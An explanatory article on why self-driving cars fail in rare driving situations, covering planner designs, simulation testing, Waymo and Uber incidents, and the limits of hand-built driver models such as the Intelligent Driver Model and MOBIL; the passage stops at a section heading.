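# Rare driving situations: why self-driving cars fail in them and how model error is bounded

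## What does the driving software do, and what is a long-tail case?

A self-driving car is a car in which software steers, accelerates and brakes in traffic. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The American company Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Most of those miles are uneventful. The hard part is handling long-tail cases, which are situations that are individually rare or under-represented in the developers' data. There are so many kinds of these situations that together they carry much of the risk.

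### One moment of driving

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, each passing its output to the next. For example, a robotaxi is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a city street. A delivery van has stopped 60 metres ahead, and another car is approaching from behind in the left lane.

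Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw readings, and the software matches them to a map to work out where the car is. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, here a stationary van and a car 25 metres back travelling at 16 metres per second. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, in this case either moving left around the van or braking behind it. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats as new readings arrive.

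Prediction differs from the software's other tasks because no sensor can measure what another driver is about to do. The software needs a driver model, a formula or program that predicts how a human road user will move. If the model predicts that the other driver will hold a steady speed, the gap should close at 2 metres per second and last more than twelve seconds, which is ample. If the driver instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap closes in about four seconds. The initial sensor readings are identical in both cases. The difference between what the model predicts and what the driver does is called model error, and it directly affects the plan the software makes.

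Driver models are also used to move the other cars in a simulator. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used a simulator that can do this with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. They also used the same formula as a simple planner for the car under test. If such a formula misrepresents how people drive, the simulated traffic has the same errors, and the test can miss failures that real drivers would provoke.

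Newer systems divide the work less clearly between modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large network whose final part both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories, with a separate layer checking the result. Those trajectories still depend on some assumption about what the driver in the left lane will do, even where no engineer wrote that assumption down.

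### Three ways to build a planner

A hand-built planner follows written rules, such as keeping a set distance from the car in front. An optimisation-based planner generates many possible paths, scores each using a cost function and a prediction of traffic, and picks the best. Dauner and colleagues built a simple example called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to make fifteen candidate paths, then simulates each for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity. It picks the path with the best score for rule-following, progress and comfort, but brakes hard if that path would hit something within two seconds.

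A learned planner gets its behaviour from training, commonly in two phases, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The network first imitates human drivers, then improves on rare and simulated cases through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). People often call these systems "end-to-end". Guan, Liu and colleagues consider the term overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), because many such systems keep internal maps, object lists and safety filters. In its narrow sense, the term means a network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such networks, and reports Waymo's view that pure versions do not meet its safety standard. Waymo and its rivals all have a commercial stake in this argument.

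### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recording of real traffic and proposes a plan, and the tester measures how far the plan is from what the human driver did. The plan never affects what happens in the recording, and Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the simulated car, so the planner's next input depends on its previous plan. Some closed-loop tests also let the surrounding traffic react, while others keep it on its recorded paths.

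The two kinds of test can rank planners in nearly opposite order. Dauner and colleagues ran both on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Kind | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | hand-built | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | optimisation-based | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
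| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |

PDM-Open, the open-loop winner, receives no information about other road users. It extrapolates the car's recent motion along the centre of the lane, which is usually close to what the human driver did. When it has to drive, small errors accumulate until the car can leave the road. The simulated traffic ran on the same formula as the first two planners, which could have helped them win, but they still scored 76 and 93 when the other cars followed their recorded paths.

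Another result gives a stronger reason to distrust open-loop scores. The team added a learned correction to PDM-Closed that changed only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller does not use. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92.

Guan and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the planner being tested in situations a human driver got into during open-loop tests, but in situations created by its own driving during closed-loop tests. Open-loop scoring also penalizes a path that differs from the human's but is equally good. Better scoring narrows the gap. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant link between distance from the human path and closed-loop performance across seven systems. A newer score that checks for collisions, road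 edges and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight systems, though that is a small sample and covers overall driving scores. The evidence is less encouraging for rare events. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests built around safety-critical events, in which strong open-loop performance did not carry over to closed loop.

### The operational design domain

Each self-driving system is designed to drive only in certain places, in certain weather and on certain types of road. These conditions are called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, also includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

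Some domains are now very wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California's regulator, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks within a mapped area, at all hours and speed limits, including in rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A car that encounters conditions outside its domain should reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping somewhere safe.

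This excludes only the categories of danger that someone can name in advance and detect in time. A company can exclude snow, but it has no practical way to exclude a sofa in the road or a driver who behaves senselessly in good weather, so most long-tail cases fall inside the domain.

### Two accounts of the long tail

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests are common, but if a developer collected its data away from construction sites, a worker in a vest is an edge case for that developer's car. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing.

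The definition also covers new combinations of ordinary things. Suppose the training data contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car can still do the wrong thing even if its perception software correctly identifies all three objects in both scenes.

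In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng argue that the long-tail problem is hard because dangerous events are rare in a space with a vast number of variables, including weather, road layout and the behaviour of every road user nearby. Almost all the data therefore carry almost no information about these events. They say that people use "long tail" loosely, and that the shape of the probability distribution is not essential to the problem. In perception, they note, the imbalance between common and rare classes often exceeds a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data can handle less than about a thousand to one. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that the noise in the training signal grows with rarity. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

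The two accounts call for different work. If Koopman is right, a developer cannot identify its edge cases from traffic statistics. It has to examine its own training set, and two companies on the same street will have different gaps. Filling gaps helps, but Koopman thinks the supply is practically endless, so someone has to deal with the situations that remain. At present that is often a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who answers queries that a driverless car sends when its software has low confidence. If Liu and Feng are right, adding the missing example may achieve little, because the training set also contains millions of ordinary ones. They recommend training that concentrates on rare events, models that can reason beyond their data, and measures that make dangerous situations less frequent.

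Koopman also holds that if a car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met an edge case. Used this way, the term only labels failures after they happen. It also excludes the possibility that a planner had plenty of examples but chose badly because its cost function was wrong.

### How negligible risks add up

Whether the shape of the tail matters is a real disagreement, and some arithmetic from Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, helps with it. Imagine two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. For the first car there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles. For the second there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. The totals are the same:

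- 100 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/1,000,000 per mile
- 100,000 × 1/100,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000 per mile

Over 200 million miles, the second car would meet about 200 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Any given kind on its list has only about a 0.2% chance of happening even once over that distance, so no single kind seems worth an engineer's time.

Liu and Feng are right that both cars have a learning problem, since every kind of failure is rare. But fixing one kind removes 1% of the first car's risk and 0.001% of the second's, which is the root of what Koopman calls the heavy-tail ceiling on testing. The shape of the distribution therefore matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to fix failures one at a time. We don't know which car is closer to a real one, and Koopman's slide on the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

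Public datasets of "long-tail" driving cover the less rare situations in this range. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's logs with automatic filters, which kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those. The result is 0.03% of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000, which is hundreds of times more common than one event per million miles. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) has an even looser definition and counts anything outside the most frequent 80% of a reference dataset as long-tail, including driving at night. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a more informative criterion, counting an unusual element only if it clearly changes what the car has to do. A good score on any of these datasets is weak evidence of how the software handles events that no dataset contains.

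### Kinds of long-tail case

Researchers sort these cases in several ways. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) separates a new object in an otherwise normal image from a change that affects the whole image. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) covers cases from shifts in sensor data up to dangerous interactions between road users. *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists rare objects, layouts, behaviours and weather, and notes that they often occur together. Sorting by what makes the software fail gives five kinds, and a scene can belong to more than one.

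Rare objects are the most familiar kind of long-tail case. Xu and colleagues include the example of a flock of birds, which has no fixed outline, so even time to collision, a standard safety measure, is difficult to calculate.

In cases of rare behaviour, the objects are ordinary but the software's model of how other drivers behave is wrong. Waymo's example is a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. The perception software may track the car perfectly while the prediction software still forecasts that it will go straight.

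Rare combinations are harder to spot, even afterwards. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with what looked like room to drive between them. The dog was standing on its hind legs, which seemed odd enough to justify slowing down. It was pulling against a thin cable leash that stretched across the gap and was invisible from the car.

Rule exceptions are situations in which the normal rule gives the wrong answer, as when a police officer at a crash scene directs traffic by hand. *Dash2Sim* describes manoeuvres that are "illegal" but correct. A planner with a heavy penalty for breaking traffic law will be biased against the manoeuvre the officer is directing.

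Events that affect a whole fleet at once cause problems for remote-assistance staffing as well as for the software. Koopman gives the example of a power outage, which can confuse many robotaxis at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of a remote assistant's time every ten hours. If the requests arrive at random, fewer than two assistants are busy on average. But if a power outage makes every car send its request in the same minute, the company needs 1,000 assistants to answer them all at once.

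## What rare situations have robotaxis got wrong on public roads?

A power outage of the kind Koopman describes hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and left Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets. Outages on that scale are rare for everyone, so this case comes first. The others involve floods, roadworks, school buses and people crossing the road, roughly from least to most common for human drivers.

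All but the last case involve Waymo cars. Waymo drives enough miles to encounter many odd situations, and it reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, so the list is a poor guide to how safe its cars are overall. Much of the evidence comes from two US federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and supervises recalls, which for robotaxis are usually over-the-air software updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes.

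### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. According to the company's explanation quoted in SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), the cars crossed over 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

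So the software could usually handle a dark signal, but the assumption that cars would need help at different times was wrong. Waymo said it had set the confirmation rule during its early deployment and was now adjusting it to the size of its fleet.

In January a Waymo lawyer declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled during San Francisco's power outages, calling the number a trade secret. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* later reported 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, and about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, gives a broader count of almost 1,600 stops lasting two minutes or more, which adds up to at least 53 hours. One car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to the mayor's texts in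 San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and later apologised for being hard for city officials to reach.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News attributes the stoppage to the loss of 5G coverage, which cut the cars off from their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. A backlog of confirmation requests and a loss of signal may both have occurred. Fewer requests would shorten the backlog but would not help a car that needs assistance and has no signal. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who deals with each car separately may not know which one has to move first.

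Waymo has since updated its software, and the closest thing to a test of the update came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. Waymo still hadn't solved the wider problem of many cars getting stuck together, but the episode doesn't prove that the December fix failed, because the trigger this time was heavy traffic.

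### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and kept going, according to the recall notice Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, WDBO reports.

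Perception therefore worked at least partly, but the planner chose to drive slowly through water when it should have stopped. The notice leaves the cause of the defect blank. Electrek (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the problem was specific to higher-speed roads. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of a rear-end crash when stopping on a fast road, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

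The flood was unusual but foreseeable. Two flash flood warnings were in force around San Antonio that day, and rescuers carried out at least one swift-water rescue nearby, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The recall covers up to 3,791 vehicles with two generations of Waymo's system, and software going back to March 2022. The software had probably had this flaw for years before deep water on a fast road exposed it.

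On the day of the incident, Waymo shrank its cars' operational design domain by changing its maps and weather controls to keep them away from fast roads when flood risk was high. This was an interim measure, and NHTSA noted in its recall letter that the final remedy was still under development. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That suggests the interim limits were too narrow. They depend on predicting where water will collect before a car gets there, which is difficult in a flash flood.

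### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks in spring 2026, although roadworks are common and highway departments plan many of them in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, in which cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

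Waymo said in the filing that its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes drove in because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better perception would not fix the second fault, because the planner ranked the dangers in the wrong order. Closures also differ in their layout of cones, signs and machinery, so any one of them can be new to the software.

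Waymo stopped its freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating them on 16 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that still entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

Even after the fix, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame in the autumn, and in November another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars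 barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It restricted freeway driving in its other cities while it reviewed the cars' performance. It said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban remains until the company shows the department that its fixes work.

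### Stopped school buses

A school bus that stops to pick up children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. This happens every school day, so it is common on real roads.

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Waymo gave this cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software mispredicted what the bus driver intended to do, and the planner then put clearing the path above the duty to remain stopped.

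Neither account of the long tail in the previous section fits this case well. The situation was familiar and the cars had no trouble detecting the bus, but the software was new. A fleet can pass thousands of school buses correctly and then start to fail after an engineer changes a prediction method for unrelated reasons.

Waymo's staff spotted the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company sent out a fix so that its cars would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

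The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses. In one, a Waymo drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

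Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo had told it about software updates. The district's total was 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

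One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

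The car was right to stop, and it would have stayed within the law if it had not requested remote assistance. Remote assistance is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but here it introduced one. The car's designers assumed that a person looking through its cameras would judge the scene better than the software, and they gave that person's answer enough weight to end a correct stop. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

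On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

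Both statements can be true. The November update may have removed the August defect but left other causes of the same mistake, and later changes may have fixed some of those. Eight months without a citation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation depends on a camera or a police officer recording the violation. The safest conclusion is that the 2025 recall did not end the problem, and that NHTSA has yet to establish whether any later change has.

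### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. The girl got out of the last of five queued cars and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h).

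Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's fast reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

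The comparison puts the human driver in the same place at the same speed. It therefore leaves out whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph beside a school at drop-off time. Some rough arithmetic suggests that this matters. Under steady braking, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds depends only on how hard the car brakes and over what distance:

- starting speed² − final speed² = 2 × deceleration × distance
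- 17² − 6² = 253
- √253 ≈ 15.9

With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching the girl. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A car still travelling at 15 mph would probably have stopped just short of her, although it would have arrived slightly later, when she was further across.

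NHTSA is investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The agency will examine whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and whether it kept to posted speed limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, NHTSA, 2026). Santa Monica police have said the girl contributed to the crash by crossing away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

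NHTSA initially described the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB found that the SUV was waiting in a queue for a stop sign. A line of cars outside a school in the morning is a fairly strong clue that a child might get out of one. A child running into the road is rare on any given trip, but much less rare at that place and time.

The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. If an assumption failed, it was that 17 mph was slow enough. Waymo's account of the crash mentions no software change.

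### The death in Tempe, 2018

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is still the best source on a pedestrian crash with a finished investigation. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone.

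The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. To predict her path, the software gave her a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", and assumed a typical goal for that label. It then refined the prediction using her previous positions. But each time the label changed, the software discarded those positions and started again. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

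| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
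| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would do so. It also never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's measured speed, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian for long enough.

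Because of these errors, the software recognised the danger too late for the car to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) needs about 42 metres to stop: 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds it takes to reach full braking, and another 16 after that. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and still had room to stop. When the software recognised the danger, at 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained.

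The software then withheld braking for another second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and expected the safety driver to step in. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

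The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and Uber's test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The situation was rare only for the software, because its designers had left this common behaviour out of the model.

Uber later changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross mid-block, to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This is limited evidence, since the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. When public testing resumed in December 2018, Uber kept its cars to a one-mile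 loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so those tests provided little evidence of how the new software would perform on a road like the one in Tempe.

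## Why do hand-built driver models fail in rare situations?

Uber's software in Tempe used a model of pedestrians that left out most crossings away from a crosswalk, so it could not predict the woman's path. Hand-built driver models have similar gaps. An engineer chooses the model's form and which facts about the traffic it uses, then fits only a handful of numbers to data. Some models compute a driver's acceleration directly from the surrounding traffic. Others assume the driver tends to pick the most rewarding action.

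### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model comes from research on traffic jams. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce congestion on German motorways. The model calculates a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing.

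- acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]
- s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| v | the driver's speed | 25 m/s |
| Δv | closing speed (own speed minus that of the car ahead) | 5 m/s |
| s | gap, bumper to bumper | 10 m |
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 33 m/s |
| T | desired time gap | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | minimum gap at a standstill | 2 m |
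| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | how sharply acceleration tails off near v₀ | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe a driver on an empty road, who accelerates at rate a from a standstill and stops accelerating on reaching v₀. The last term makes the driver brake when the gap s is small compared with the desired gap s*. The desired gap is the sum of the standstill distance, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an allowance for closing speed.

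The allowance produces realistic braking. A driver approaching a stationary obstacle would stop just in time by braking steadily at v²/2s. If v²/2s is below b, the formula gives gentler braking at first, and if it is above b, the formula gives harder braking than necessary until the situation is under control. In both cases the braking tends towards b. Treiber and colleagues call the model accident-free because it responds to closing speed in this way.

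In steady traffic the results are sensible. With the values in the table, a driver following another car at 25 m/s settles about 48 metres behind it, a gap of just under two seconds.

### What happens when a car cuts in

Now suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s moves into the lane 10 metres ahead of this driver.

- s* = 2 + 25 × 1.5 + (25 × 5)/(2 × √1.5) ≈ 90.5 m
- acceleration = 1 × [1 − (25/33)⁴ − (90.5/10)²] ≈ −81 m/s²

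*Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) takes 8 m/s² as the physical limit on braking, so the formula gives a deceleration roughly ten times what tyres can deliver. If the other car holds its speed, the driver can avoid hitting it by braking steadily at only 5²/(2 × 10) = 1.25 m/s².

The 2000 paper considered only single-lane traffic, where gaps change smoothly. A cut-in shrinks the gap suddenly, and because the formula squares the ratio of the desired gap to the actual one, the braking it calculates rises sharply. Kesting and colleagues add that the braking term guards against the worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes to a standstill. Real drivers assume this won't happen without a reason, so they often follow less than a second behind the car ahead, usually without crashing.

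Different parameters do not cure the problem. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give typical values for several kinds of driver. Putting those values into the same cut-in gives these results:

| Driver | Desired time gap | Comfortable braking | Braking after the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1.8 s | 1 m/s² | 124 m/s² |
| Normal | 1.5 s | 2 m/s² | 82 m/s² |
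| Aggressive | 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | 51 m/s² |

Software can cap the braking at 8 m/s², but the capped value can still mislead a planner. If the car cutting in is a robotaxi that uses the formula to predict the driver behind, it will predict an immediate emergency stop that keeps the two cars more than 8 metres apart. A real driver needs time to react. After one second without braking, the gap is 5 metres and the driver needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². After 1.5 seconds the driver needs 5 m/s², and after about 1.7 seconds even 8 m/s² is too little. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds hits the robotaxi. The formula exaggerates how hard an attentive driver brakes and rules out the distracted driver, who is the real danger.

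*An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (Treiber and Kesting, 2010) lists the overreaction to cut-ins as a "minor" imperfection. That is fair for studying traffic flow, because the error barely affects average speeds. In one of the 2009 simulations, a car merged 10 metres ahead of another with both travelling at 80 km/h. The original formula made the following car brake at the 8 m/s² limit, while a corrected version kept braking within 2 m/s². Yet the car's lowest speed was about 68 km/h with the original and 69 km/h with the correction. The difference in braking can still matter a great deal when a planner has to decide whether there is room to merge.

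The corrected version also calculates how hard the driver would have to brake if both cars kept their present acceleration. When the original formula gives much harder braking than that, the correction moves the result most of the way toward the lower value. In the cut-in example, using the 2009 paper's setting for the strength of the correction, it gives about 3.5 m/s², which is firm but plausible. The public simulator now runs a variant of this kind, according to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a page on its website. The correction still assumes that drivers react without delay, so it doesn't address the case of the driver with the phone.

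### MOBIL, a rule for changing lanes

The Intelligent Driver Model covers only accelerating and braking. Simulators often pair it with MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". Treiber and Kesting give the rule as two conditions, both of which must hold before a simulated driver changes lane:

- safety: the new follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −b_safe
- incentive: the driver's own gain + p × (the new follower's gain + the old follower's gain) > threshold

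Each "gain" is the acceleration after the lane change minus the acceleration before it, both calculated with the car-following formula. The politeness factor p is how much the driver cares about others, from 0 for a selfish driver to 1 for one who counts other people's losses as much as their own. Suppose a change would raise the driver's acceleration by 1 m/s², lower the new follower's by 1.5 and raise the old follower's by 0.2, with a threshold of 0.2. If p is 0.3, the total is 0.61 and the driver changes lanes, but if p is 1, the total is −0.3 and the driver stays in the lane.

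The 2008 paper sets b_safe at about 4 m/s². In the worked cut-in, the new follower would need to brake at 81 m/s², so MOBIL forbids the manoeuvre. With these speeds and parameters, it allows a change only when the gap is at least 42 metres. People squeeze into much smaller gaps, and MOBIL cannot predict those lane changes because it forbids them. Engineers also use the rule outside traffic research. *MOBIL-based Traffic Prediction and Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Highway Driving* describes a planner that uses MOBIL to predict which way surrounding cars will move. If such a planner had no other source of predictions, it would not anticipate the tight cut-in.

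The safety condition also prevents lane changes from causing crashes, as long as the car-following formula is crash-free. That is convenient for simulating traffic, but it removes the events that matter most for safety. Kesting and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. They warned that the simulated crashes that sometimes happen for numerical or physical reasons have no "explanatory or predictive power".

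### The noisily rational driver

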